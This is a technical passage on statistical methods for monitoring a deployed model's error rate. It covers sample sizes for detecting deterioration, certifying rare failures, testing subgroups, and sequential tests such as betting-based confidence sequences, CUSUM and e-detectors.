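| Reference labels | Deployment labels with Hoeffding bounds, about 50% power | Deployment labels with exact binomial bounds, about 50% power | Deployment labels with a direct test, 95% power |
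|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 37,000 | 670 | 1,020 |
| 10,000 | 1,400 | 300 | 650 |

When each prediction is scored as either right or wrong, replacing Hoeffding's bound with the exact one has no drawback for the operator. With 1,000 reference labels, it cuts the number of labelled cases a test needs by a factor of more than 50. More reference labels still help, and even the direct test needs at least about 390 of them to reach 95% power. The developers have to collect these labels before conditions change.

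When a change to the model or its software may have caused a deterioration, developers can also save labels by running the old and new versions on the same cases and looking only at the cases that just one version gets right. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach, known as McNemar's test, to check whether compressing a language model has reduced its accuracy. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these disagreements is equally likely to favour either one. When accuracy is around 50% and the versions disagree on 10% of cases, the measured difference in accuracy has about a fifth of the variance it would have with separate samples. By the paper's power formula, detecting a 5-point drop with 95% power then takes about 430 cases, compared with about 2,200 for each version in separate samples.

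*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calculates that detecting a 1-point difference still takes thousands of paired cases, even at 80% power and a false-positive rate of 16%. A monitor for shifts in the data can't use paired cases, because the patients who arrive after launch are not the patients in the reference sample.

### Rare failures

Some failures are so rare that a test might find none, as when a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 cases. An operator who wants to certify that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 has to reverse the hypotheses. The null hypothesis is now that the rate is at least that high, and the data have to refute it. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, this falls to 5% at

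n = ln 0.05/ln 0.9999 ≈ 30,000.

The general rule is that n cases without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n.

Many safety tests of language models are too small to certify a rate of harmful output below 1 in 1,000, which takes 2,995 prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. Seven of the eight are large enough to certify a rate below 1 in 100. One of the eight, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts, and a model that produces harmful output once in 1,000 cases would pass it without a failure 73% of the time.

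A test needs more cases if it allows more failures. To show with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, *CORE-RL* (2026) requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. For a limit of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, the same method gives about 30,000, 47,000 and 63,000 cases. The operator has to choose the sample size and the number of allowed failures in advance, because extending the test after a failure changes the error probability. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) notes that a test extended this way needs a sequential method. A model that meets the limit can still fail the zero-failure test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it gets through 30,000 cases without a failure only 22% of the time.

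A monitor for rare failures has the harder job of noticing that a rate has doubled from 1 to 2 in 10,000. Relative entropy measures how hard two rates are to tell apart. For a true rate q and a rival rate p, it is

D(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the average evidence that each case provides for q over p, measured as the logarithm of how much more probable the case is under q. A failure is twice as probable at 2 in 10,000 as at 1 in 10,000, so it adds ln 2, or 0.693. A case without a failure subtracts about 0.0001. If the true rate is 2 in 10,000, then 10,000 cases contain two failures on average, and the evidence grows by 2 × 0.693 − 1.000 = 0.386. Each case thus contributes D = 0.0000386. To make the data 20 times more probable under the higher rate, the total has to reach ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes

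n = ln 20/D ≈ 78,000 cases.

This figure is only a useful guide, because it describes average evidence and ignores random variation. With 78,000 cases, an exact test at the 5% level raises an alarm at 14 failures and has about 70% power. Reaching 95% power takes about 157,000 cases, with an alarm at 23 failures, which is more than five months of data at 1,000 labelled cases a day. Hoeffding's bound would require about 600 million cases, because it allows for a variance of 0.25 when the true variance is about 0.0001 to 0.0002.

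Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, also point out that asymptotic formulas in general give no concrete guarantee at a finite sample size. Their own theorems hold at finite sizes and cover unequal error probabilities, but they give the required sample size only up to unspecified constant factors, so an operator who needs a number still has to compute the binomial probabilities.

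### Subgroups

A test of the overall error rate can miss serious harm to a small group. If 5% of patients come from one clinic and the model's error rate for them rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises only from 10% to 12%, which is within the 15% limit. To test that clinic against the same limit, the operator needs 624 labels from its patients, which would take about 12,500 labels if patients were chosen at random across all clinics.

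Testing many groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If every group is exactly at the limit, twenty independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests a Bonferroni correction for such separate checks. For twenty groups, each test would run at the 0.25% level, which raises the requirement to about 1,100 labels per group and 22,000 in all.

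With fewer labels, an operator can detect only large rises in a group. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) requires the user to set a minimum group size and a minimum change worth detecting, and recommends groups of at least 100 cases for decent power. For the classifier, an exact test at the 5% level with 100 labels has 95% power only when a group's error rate reaches about 29%. Labelling extra cases from a few groups where harm is most likely or most serious seems better than testing every group with low power.

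### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance affects how often the monitor misses deterioration or raises unnecessary alarms, as well as how much data it needs. Suppose the operator has 624 labels and lowers the tolerance from 5 points to 2, so that the limit is 12%. The monitor then raises an alarm at 89 errors instead of 109, and its power against an error rate of 17% rises from 39% to 97%. But it also raises an alarm 71% of the time when the error rate is 15%, which the original tolerance would allow. If the operator instead raises the tolerance from 5 points to 8, the alarm comes at 129 errors, and the power against an error rate of 20% falls from 95% to 35%. Restoring it to 95% would take about 4,200 labels.

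More data cannot settle whether an error rate of 15% should count as harmful. Dolin and colleagues want the tolerance to reflect a clinically meaningful drop in performance, so the operator should set it by weighing the harm from extra errors against the drawbacks of withdrawing or retraining the model. If the test needs more labels than the operator has, raising the tolerance increases the number needed, because it narrows the gap between the tolerance and the error rates that the monitor has to catch. The operator can instead collect labels for longer, or accept lower power or more false alarms.

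The table gives sample sizes, rounded to two significant figures, for a known limit, a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 95%. The base rate is the highest error rate the operator tolerates.

| Base rate | Rate to detect | Gap in percentage points | Labels, normal approximation | Labels, Hoeffding's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 20% | 5 | 620 | 2,400 |
| 15% | 17% | 2 | 3,600 | 15,000 |
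| 15% | 16% | 1 | 14,000 | 60,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 5 | 290 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1,600 | 60,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 16,000 | 6 million |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.01 | 160,000 | 600 million |

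## Monitoring continuously with labels

The sample sizes so far apply to a single test on a number of cases fixed in advance. A deployment monitor tests again whenever labels arrive, and every test is another chance of a false alarm.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

Suppose the classifier's error rate is exactly at the 15% limit, and at the end of each day the operator tests all the labels collected so far at the 5% level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 8% after two days and about 17% after ten. It approaches 100% as testing continues, because the law of the iterated logarithm implies that a running average will eventually differ from its mean by more than any fixed number of standard deviations.

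Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the effect of repeated checking on simulated streams of zeros and ones with a true mean of 0.6. They used the normal approximation to compute a lower confidence bound that should exceed the true mean only 10% of the time, and tried 100 sample sizes between 20 and 1,000. When they drew fresh data for each sample size and checked the bound once, it exceeded the true mean about 10% of the time. When they instead followed 1,000 streams and counted a failure if the bound had been wrong at any point so far, the failure rate soon passed 10% and kept rising.

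The usual repair is a Bonferroni correction, but a monitor with no end date has to split the permitted probability δ into infinitely many shares. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried shares of δ/2ⁱ and of 6δ/(π²i²) for the i-th test, testing after every 25 cases. For the same stream, the normal approximation gives these margins below the observed mean:

| Cases so far | Single test | Shares of 6δ/(π²i²) | Shares of δ/2ⁱ |
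|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 4.0 points | 10.0 points | 11.5 points |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 6.1 points | 11.4 points |

With shares of δ/2ⁱ, the margin hardly shrinks, because the permitted error probability falls fast enough to offset the benefit of more data. Such a monitor would never detect a rise of 10 points. The margin does shrink under the other correction, but testing after every case instead of every 25 widens it from 6.1 to 8.2 points at 1,000 cases.

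The tests at 1,000 and 1,025 cases share almost all their data, so they usually fail together. Bonferroni loses power because it allows for tests that never fail together. A better method would use the overlap in data, and in the simulation a bound based on betting was tighter than both corrections at every sample size.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

Imagine a gambler who thinks the classifier's error rate is above 15%. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each case before its label arrives. If Xᵢ is the loss on case i, m the limit and λᵢ the size of the bet, the wealth after t cases is

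Wₜ = (1 + λ₁(X₁ − m)) × (1 + λ₂(X₂ − m)) × … × (1 + λₜ(Xₜ − m)).

The gambler can choose λᵢ using all earlier cases, but not case i itself. Keeping λᵢ between 0 and 1/m ensures that the wealth never becomes negative.

If the error rate is exactly m, each factor has an expected value of 1. Whatever the betting strategy, the wealth is then a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. If the error rate is below m, the wealth is a supermartingale, whose expected next value is at most its current value. Large wealth is therefore evidence that the error rate is above m. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, prove that every nonnegative martingale that starts at 1 and tests a constant mean of bounded losses is the wealth from some betting strategy of this form, if negative bets are also allowed.

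Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often the gambler can get rich by luck. For a nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1,

P(Wₜ ≥ 1/δ for some t) ≤ δ.

To prove this, suppose the gambler stops betting as soon as the wealth reaches 1/δ. Stopping early cannot turn a fair or unfavourable game into a favourable one, so the expected wealth after n cases is still at most 1. Let p be the probability that the gambler has stopped by then. The wealth is at least 1/δ if the gambler has stopped and is never negative otherwise, so the expected wealth is at least p/δ. Hence p ≤ δ. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the probability of ever reaching 1/δ.

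An operator who raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, and can check after every case without correcting for the repeated checks.

### A betting test on ten cases

A convenient bet for the classifier is λ = 0.392. An error then multiplies the wealth by 4/3, which is 20%/15%, and a correct answer multiplies it by 16/17, which is 80%/85%. The wealth equals the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observed results at a 20% error rate divided by their probability at 15%. Here are ten cases with three errors:

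| Case | Loss | Factor | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.941 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.941 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.941 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.31 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.941 | 1.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.333 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.941 | 1.55 |

The observed error rate is 30%, twice the limit, but ten cases are weak evidence and the wealth is still far below 20. Even the best constant bet in hindsight, λ = 1.18, would have reached only 2.06. With λ = 0.392, ten errors in a row would bring the wealth to 17.8, and an eleventh would trigger the alarm.

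The limit on false alarms holds for any bets, but the power depends on choosing them well. With λ = 2, an error multiplies the wealth by 2.7 and a correct answer multiplies it by 0.7. If the true error rate is 20%, the logarithm of the wealth then falls by about 0.09 per case on average, and the gambler will probably lose nearly everything despite being right that the error rate is too high. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend strategies that adjust the bets to the losses seen so far. The initial wealth can also be divided among several constant bets, so that one of them is close to the best constant bet, and the wealth from each added up.

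### From bets to a confidence sequence

A lower bound on the risk itself is useful because the limit may not be a fixed number. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas obtain one by playing a separate game for every possible risk m between 0 and 1. After each case, they discard every m whose game has reached a wealth of 1/δ. By Ville's inequality, the game for the true risk has probability at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, the remaining values contain the true risk after every case simultaneously. Statisticians call such a series of bounds a confidence sequence.

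For a lower bound, the gambler bets in each game that the true risk is higher than m. Suppose the bet is λ = 1/(2m), so that a correct answer halves the wealth. After nine of the ten cases above, with three errors, the wealth is at least 20 in the game for every m below 4.8%, so the lower bound is 4.8%. The correct answer on case 10 halves the wealth in every game, and recalculating the bound would give only 3.8%. The operator can keep 4.8% because the guarantee covers all the bounds together. An exact binomial bound for a single look at ten cases would be 8.7%, so continuous monitoring with this simple strategy gives a much looser bound in such a small sample.

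### Podkopaev and Ramdas's test

For continuous monitoring, Podkopaev and Ramdas keep the upper bound on the launch risk described earlier and use a confidence sequence as the lower bound on the risk in use. Let R₀ be the risk at launch, ε the tolerance and R̄ₜ the running risk after t cases. The null hypothesis is

R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε for every t.

If all cases after launch come from one distribution, R̄ₜ is simply the risk in use, and this is the same hypothesis as before. The operator computes an upper bound U from the reference sample once, such that R₀ ≤ U with probability at least 1 − δ_S. After each new case or batch, the operator computes a lower bound Lₜ. These lower bounds must form a confidence sequence, so that Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ for every t with probability at least 1 − δ_T. The monitor raises an alarm the first time that

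Lₜ > U + ε.

The proof that its lifetime false-alarm probability is at most δ_S + δ_T takes one line of algebra. Suppose both bounds are right and the null hypothesis is true. Then

Lₜ ≤ R̄ₜ ≤ R₀ + ε ≤ U + ε

at every t, and no alarm occurs. As with the single test, a false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong, which has probability at most δ_S + δ_T. For a relative tolerance, the same argument works with (1 + ε)U in place of U + ε. With a fixed limit there is no U to estimate, and the operator can spend all of δ on Lₜ.

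Suppose the operator again allows a 2.5% chance of error for each bound. If the classifier made 1,000 errors on 10,000 reference cases, the exact binomial upper bound U is 10.6%, and the monitor raises an alarm when Lₜ passes 15.6%. With 100 errors on 1,000 reference cases, U is 12.0% and the alarm threshold is 17.0%.

The guarantee averages over possible reference samples as well as possible streams. An unlucky reference sample can put U below R₀, and a stream close to the limit may then trigger a false alarm almost surely. If an operator uses the same reference sample for monitors at twenty hospitals, one unlucky sample can cause false alarms at many of them.

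### Constant risk and drifting risk

The betting confidence sequence assumes that the expected loss on each case, given the earlier ones, stays the same. The rest of the distribution can change, so the losses may become more or less variable. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas even let an adversary choose each new distribution after seeing the bets, as long as its mean stays fixed. But the bound can fail when a deployed model's risk drifts, as it often does.

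Suppose the classifier's error rate is 10% for 1,000 cases and 20% for the next 1,000. The running risk never exceeds 15%, so the null hypothesis is true throughout. A gambler who bets nothing on the first 1,000 cases and then uses λ = 0.392 would typically finish with wealth of about 8,000, and the monitor would almost certainly have raised an alarm. This alarm is false under the stated null hypothesis, though the operator might welcome it because the current error rate is above the limit.

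The failure comes from changing the bets. With a constant bet λ and independent cases whose error rates are p₁, p₂, …, the expected wealth after t cases is the product of the factors 1 + λ(pᵢ − m). A product of positive numbers with a given average is largest when they are all equal, so the expected wealth is at most (1 + λ(R̄ₜ − m))ᵗ, where R̄ₜ is the running risk. This bound is at most 1 if the running risk is within the limit m. The wealth grows on average during the bad spell, so it is not a supermartingale, but it is an e-process. *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests* (Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas, 2025) defines an e-process as a nonnegative process whose expected value is at most 1 at any time the gambler may choose to stop, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. The proof of Ville's inequality uses only this property, so the alarm at 1/δ remains valid. The paper also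 notes that for some null hypotheses every supermartingale is useless, while an e-process can still detect a violation.

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead replace the betting bound with an empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence from Howard and colleagues (2021). Let Sₜ be the sum of the losses minus the sum of their expected values, and let Vₜ be the sum of squared differences between each loss and the average of the losses before it. For any λ from 0 up to but not including 1, the process

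exp(λSₜ − ψ(λ)Vₜ), where ψ(λ) = −ln(1 − λ) − λ,

stays at or below a supermartingale that starts at 1, however the expected losses change, because Sₜ subtracts each case's own expected loss. The method averages this process over many values of λ and finds the largest Sₜ for which the average stays below 1/δ_T. If u(Vₜ) denotes this value, the lower bound on the running risk is the observed average loss minus u(Vₜ)/t. Steadier losses give a smaller Vₜ and a tighter bound. There is no simple formula for u, but software can compute it.

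An operator who receives labels in batches should choose carefully what counts as one observation, because the choice affects how quickly the margin can shrink and how cases are weighted. In their restatement of the test, Zhang and colleagues average the losses within each round and feed the bound one number per round. Since λ is below 1, u(Vₜ) is at least ln(1/δ_T), which is 3.7 for δ_T = 2.5%. The margin after t rounds is therefore at least 3.7/t, so it cannot fall to 5 points before round 74, even if every round has 1,000 labels. With one round a day, that takes more than two months. If the operator feeds the same formula one case at a time, this minimum falls to 5 points after 74 cases. The running risk then weights every case equally, whereas with one number per round, a day with 20 labels counts as much as a day with 1,000.

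### The experiments of 2022

Podkopaev and Ramdas presented the test at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2022, with experiments on simulated data and on small image classifiers.

The main simulation uses the overlapping classes described earlier, with class 1 making up 25% of cases at launch and an error rate of 12.7%. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the shift becomes harmful when class 1 exceeds about 44% of cases. Podkopaev and Ramdas used 1,000 reference cases and tried twenty proportions of class 1 from 10% to 90%. For each proportion, they ran the test 250 times on up to 2,000 new cases. More harmful shifts raised alarms more often and after fewer cases, and the betting bounds gave the most powerful test. But in a separate comparison with class 1 at 75%, the betting bound was tighter than Howard and colleagues' bound only while there were few cases.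 An operator who uses Howard and colleagues' bound to allow for drift may therefore lose little tightness.

They then raised the share of class 1 from 25% to 85%, by 10 points after every 200 cases. The test for a rise in running risk consistently detected the change. The classifier's current error rate passes the 17.7% limit at case 401, but the running risk does not pass it until about case 945. Between those cases the null hypothesis is still true, so any alarm would be false. This delay grows with the length of time the classifier performed well before the change.

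Another simulation tested a harmful covariate shift. One class lay around the centre of a circle and the other along part of its edge, so a straight line could separate them. After launch, the second class spread around the whole circle, and the line misclassified roughly 30% of cases. With only 100 reference cases and a tolerance of 10 points, the test raised an alarm after few new cases.

In their first experiment on real data, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small network on clean MNIST digits, then gave it either clean images or images with one of three corruptions. They supplied the images in batches of 50, used a tolerance of 10 points and repeated each setting 50 times. Shifting the digits or otherwise transforming their position consistently triggered the alarm, although this is arguably the corruption that troubles a human reader least. Motion blur and an added zigzag line did not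 trigger it. Five retrained networks gave the same result, so it was not specific to one training run.

The second experiment monitored prediction sets for CIFAR-10 photographs. The network was about 80.5% accurate, and Podkopaev and Ramdas had tuned the sets to miss the correct label at most 10% of the time. They treated a further 5 percentage points of misses as harmful. They then added fog to the photographs at three levels, and only the heaviest consistently raised an alarm. The result was the same when they tuned the sets to miss at most 5% of the time.

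These experiments show that the test can separate harmful shifts from harmless ones when every label is available. The evidence for the false-alarm guarantee is its proof, since the experiments on real images check it only weakly. The error rate on clean images is so far below the limit that almost any reasonable test would avoid a false alarm.

### How soon an alarm can come

The theorem limits false alarms but does not guarantee an alarm by any particular time. The delay depends mainly on the gap between the risk limit and the new risk, and no test can reduce it below a certain minimum.

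For a fixed limit of 15% and a true error rate of 20%, the relative entropy, or average evidence per case, is

D = 0.2 ln(0.20/0.15) + 0.8 ln(0.80/0.85) = 0.00904.

If the monitor stops after τ cases, it has collected E[τ] × D of evidence on average. Suppose somebody sees only whether it ever raised an alarm, and not the cases themselves. This cannot provide more evidence than all the cases together. A monitor that eventually detects the deterioration raises an alarm with probability 1 at a 20% error rate, and with probability at most δ at 15%. The alarm is therefore at least 1/δ times as probable at the higher rate, and provides at least ln(1/δ) of evidence. Hence

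E[τ] ≥ ln(1/δ)/D.

With δ = 5%, the minimum is 3.00/0.00904, or about 330 labels. Agrawal and colleagues prove this bound for any null hypothesis and alternative. The bound uses the distribution in the null hypothesis that is hardest to tell from the true one. Their theorem assumes independent cases from one distribution and a test that is certain to raise an alarm eventually.

| True error rate | Minimum average number of labels, limit 15%, δ = 5% |
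|---|---|
| 30% | 42 |
| 25% | 89 |
| 20% | 330 |
| 17% | 2,000 |
| 16% | 7,800 |

A sequential monitor can therefore respond to a severe deterioration within a day, and the operator does not have to guess its severity in advance.

With the likelihood-ratio bet of λ = 0.392, the average number of labels needed to detect a rise to 20% is close to the minimum. The error that triggers the alarm takes the logarithm of the wealth past ln 20 by at most ln(4/3), so the average is at most (ln 20 + ln(4/3))/D, or about 363 labels. A single exact test needs 624 labels for 95% power. The sequential test is therefore faster on average, but its waiting time varies a lot. By a normal approximation, half of the alarms come within about 260 labels, and catching 95% of the deteriorations takes about 900, which is more than the exact test needs.

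This bet also assumes that the operator knows the error rate will be 20%. Practical methods have to cover many possible rates. The table shows roughly when each method would raise an alarm if the observed error rate settled at 20%, again with a fixed limit of 15% and δ = 5%. The last two rows use confidence sequences for which Podkopaev and Ramdas give explicit formulas.

| Method | Labels |
|---|---|
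| Likelihood ratio for exactly 20% | 330 |
| Initial wealth spread evenly over likelihood ratios for 15% to 35% | 500 |
| Empirical-Bernstein confidence sequence | 700 |
| Hoeffding confidence sequence | 1,400 |

When the loss records only whether a prediction is right or wrong, splitting the wealth across likelihood ratios seems the best choice. This is equivalent to a mixture of constant bets, so it is also valid when the error rate drifts.

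Estimating the risk at launch raises these figures. With 10,000 reference labels and the alarm at 15.6%, the minimum for the deployment stream rises from 330 to about 540 labels, partly because only half of δ is now available for that stream. With 1,000 reference labels and the alarm at 17.0%, the minimum is about 1,200 labels.

For very small gaps, the minimum in the first table is too low. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the new error rate is not known in advance, the average number of labels generally has to grow at least as fast as (1/D) × ln ln(1/D) as the gap shrinks. To detect smaller rises, a monitor has to stay sensitive over longer stretches of data and limit false alarms in all of them. The factor ln ln(1/D) grows very slowly. For an error rate of 15.1%, it is only about 2.5, while the minimum without it is already about 765,000 labels.

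## Detecting a change that comes late

The test on the running risk reacts more slowly the longer the model has worked well. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of its first 10,000 cases and on 20% of all later ones. After s of these later cases, it has made 1,000 + 0.2s errors on average, so the running risk exceeds the 15% limit when

(1,000 + 0.2s)/(10,000 + s) > 0.15,

which means s > 10,000. At 1,000 cases a day, ten good days mask ten bad ones, during which the classifier makes 1,000 more errors than it would have made at its launch rate. A good year would mask a bad year. A smaller rise takes even longer to show. If the new error rate is 17%, the running risk needs 25,000 cases to reach the limit, and the monitor needs more cases after that to be confident that it has.

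A gambler who bets a constant λ = 0.392 from the first case has the same problem. The logarithm of the gambler's wealth falls by about 0.026 per case while the error rate is 10% and rises by only 0.009 per case once the error rate is 20%. After the first 10,000 cases it is about −258, and the gambler then needs about 29,000 cases at the 20% error rate to reach a wealth of 20.

An operator who looks only at a moving window of recent cases has to choose its length. A window of 624 labels is long enough to detect a rise to 20% but usually misses a rise to 17%, while a window long enough to detect the smaller rise reacts slowly to severe deterioration. *E-detectors* points out that the best length depends on the size of the change, which the operator doesn't know.

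### CUSUM

The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, lets the data choose where the window begins. Let Lₙ be the factor by which case n multiplies the gambler's wealth, here 4/3 for an error and 16/17 for a correct answer. Starting from M₀ = 0, CUSUM computes

Mₙ = Lₙ × max(Mₙ₋₁, 1)

and raises an alarm when Mₙ reaches a threshold. If the previous value is below 1, the procedure discards it and starts again from 1. The result is the largest wealth that any gambler could have now by starting with 1 at some earlier case and betting ever since. Good performance before a change therefore can't build up a deficit.

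The Shiryaev-Roberts procedure adds up the wealth from all these starting points instead of taking the largest:

Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1).

The table applies both to the ten cases of the earlier betting example.

| Case | Loss | Wealth from one start | CUSUM | Shiryaev-Roberts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.83 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.18 | 1.33 | 3.77 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.11 | 1.25 | 4.49 |
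| 5 | 0 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 5.17 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 5.80 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.48 | 9.07 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 9.48 |
| 9 | 1 | 1.65 | 1.86 | 13.97 |
| 10 | 0 | 1.55 | 1.75 | 14.09 |

CUSUM ends slightly above the single gambler because it discarded the first two correct answers. The Shiryaev-Roberts value of 14.09 is also weak evidence, because its expected value after ten cases is 10 when the error rate is exactly 15%.

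### The shortest possible delay

A change detector has to balance its average run length against its detection delay. The delay can depend on what happened before the change, so statisticians usually study the worst-case delay. This is the expected number of cases from the change to the alarm, maximized over all possible change times and earlier data. For CUSUM, the worst history leaves the statistic at 1 or below when the change comes.

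Lorden proved in 1971 that no detector can do much better than a simple formula. In the form that Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give, the smallest worst-case delay among detectors with an average run length of at least A is approximately

ln(A)/D,

where D is the relative entropy between the distributions after and before the change. The ratio of the true minimum to this formula tends to 1 as A grows. CUSUM achieves the minimum exactly when both distributions are known, according to *E-detectors*.

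The formula has the same form as the minimum for a sequential test, ln(1/δ)/D, with A in place of 1/δ. An operator who knew when the change would come and started a test at that moment with δ = 1/A would need about this many cases. To first order, therefore, not knowing the time of the change lengthens the delay only by requiring this small δ.

Suppose the operator wants an average run length of 100,000 cases, whose natural logarithm is 11.5. If the null hypothesis is that the error rate is still 10%, then D = 0.0444 for a rise to 20%, and the formula gives a delay of about 260 cases. If the monitor has to tolerate benign shift to any error rate up to 15%, D must be calculated from the tolerated rate closest to 20%, which is 15%. D is then 0.00904, and the delay rises to about 1,270 cases, which is about five times as long, to first order.

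Both figures are too high for a run length of 100,000, because the formula leaves out terms that are still large at that length. A standard approximation, which treats the logarithm of the CUSUM statistic as a continuous random motion, gives delays of about 160 and 640 cases, which differ by a factor of four. It also gives the average wait for an alarm at other error rates. In the table, the operator has set each detector's threshold so that the average wait is 100,000 cases at the highest error rate in its null hypothesis.

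| Steady error rate | Average wait, null of exactly 10% | Average wait, null of any rate up to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | over 10 billion |
| 12.5% | 4,000 | 50 million |
| 15% | 640 | 100,000 |
| 20% | 160 | 640 |

An error rate of 12.5% is within the limit, but at that rate the detector whose null is exactly 10% would raise an unwanted alarm about every four days. The tolerant detector would almost never raise one, and it still detects a rise to 20% within a day on average. The extra delay seems well worth it for this classifier.

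### Restarting tests without a known distribution

Classical CUSUM requires the distribution of the losses both before and after the change. An operator may know neither, especially if the loss is graded or the error rate drifts.

Podkopaev and Ramdas use a construction from Lorden's paper that turns any sequential test into a change detector. The operator starts a new copy of the test at every case and raises an alarm as soon as any copy does. If each copy has a lifetime false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average run length is at least 1/δ. To guarantee an average run length of 100,000 cases this way, each copy needs δ = 1/100,000. One copy starts just as the change happens, so earlier good cases don't dilute its running risk, and the detector raises an alarm no later than this copy does. The drawback is that the operator has t tests to update after t cases, so the total computation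 grows with the square of the stream's length.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo avoid most of this work in *E-detectors*. An e-detector is a nonnegative process M that satisfies

E[M_τ] ≤ E[τ]

for every rule τ for stopping, under every distribution in the null hypothesis. To see why the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure is one, imagine that a gambler stakes one new unit of money before each case and leaves all earlier winnings in the game. If the error rate is at most 15%, the game is at best fair, so the gambler's expected holdings are at most the amount staked, which is one unit per case.

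The guarantee on run length follows immediately. If N is the time when M first reaches A, then

A ≤ E[M_N] ≤ E[N],

so the average run length is at least A. The argument works at any finite run length and does not use the distribution of the losses, only the fairness of the bets. For losses between 0 and 1, the operator can use the bets from the previous section.

CUSUM is also an e-detector, because its value never exceeds the Shiryaev-Roberts value. But if both use the threshold A, Shiryaev-Roberts always raises an alarm at least as early. *E-detectors* therefore recommends Shiryaev-Roberts when the operator doesn't know the distribution before the change well enough to compute a lower threshold for CUSUM.

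The bound on the worst-case delay for either procedure is

ln(A)/D + V/D² + 1,

where D and V are the mean and variance of ln L for a case after the change. It assumes that the cases after the change are independent draws from one distribution. For a rise to 20% with A = 100,000, it comes to about 1,510 cases.

This figure also assumes a bet chosen for an error rate of exactly 20%. If the operator knows only a range for the new rate, the method averages several e-detectors with different bets, and the average is also an e-detector. For a range of 17% to 40%, the bound for a rise to 20% grows to about 2,100 cases. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), a review, notes that the number of cases needed depends on the alarm threshold and on the gap between the distributions before and after the change.

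*E-detectors* demonstrates the method on a basketball team, the Cleveland Cavaliers. The null hypothesis was that the team's expected points difference was at most −1 per game, and the only other assumption was that no difference exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the detector raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

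For a stream of errors, the null hypothesis is that every case has an error probability of at most 15%, given all the cases before it. The cases need not be independent, and the error rate can drift as long as it stays within the limit. But this hypothesis is stricter than a limit on the running risk. If half of the classifier's weekend cases are difficult, its error rate is 17.5% at weekends, which violates the null hypothesis even if the average for the week is 12%. An operator who finds such weekends acceptable could treat each week's average loss as one observation, but the alarm would then be slower.

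If the limit is the launch risk plus a tolerance ε, the operator can set it to U + ε, where U is an upper bound on the launch risk from the reference sample. With 10,000 reference labels this limit is 15.6%, and Lorden's formula then gives about 1,680 cases instead of 1,270. U does not need an error probability as small as 1/100,000. Even if it is wrong 2.5% of the time, the run length averaged over reference samples is at least 97,500 cases.

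### Comparing recent cases with earlier ones

Shekhar and Ramdas build a change detector from two confidence sequences. The forward one uses the cases in the order they arrive. After each new case, the operator also computes a backward one, which starts with the newest case and works back to the first. If nothing has changed, both should contain the true risk. After a change, the backward sequence soon settles near the new risk, while the forward one has already settled near the old risk. The detector raises an alarm when the two no longer overlap.

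If each confidence sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. For 100,000 cases, α has to be about 1 in 200,000. When the risk before the change is known, the expected delay is at most 3/(1 − α) times the number of cases that the confidence sequence needs to become narrower than the change. For losses between 0 and 1, this number grows in proportion to

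σ² × (ln(1/Δ) + ln(1/α))/Δ²,

where Δ is the change in risk and σ² the variance of the losses after it. Halving the change roughly quadruples the delay, as under Lorden's bound, and the simulations agreed.

When the earlier risk is unknown, the detector must estimate it from the stream. The delay bound then holds only if the forward sequence is correct and enough cases precede the change. No method of this kind can detect a change that comes right after the first case, because the data would look just like data from a stream that had always been bad.

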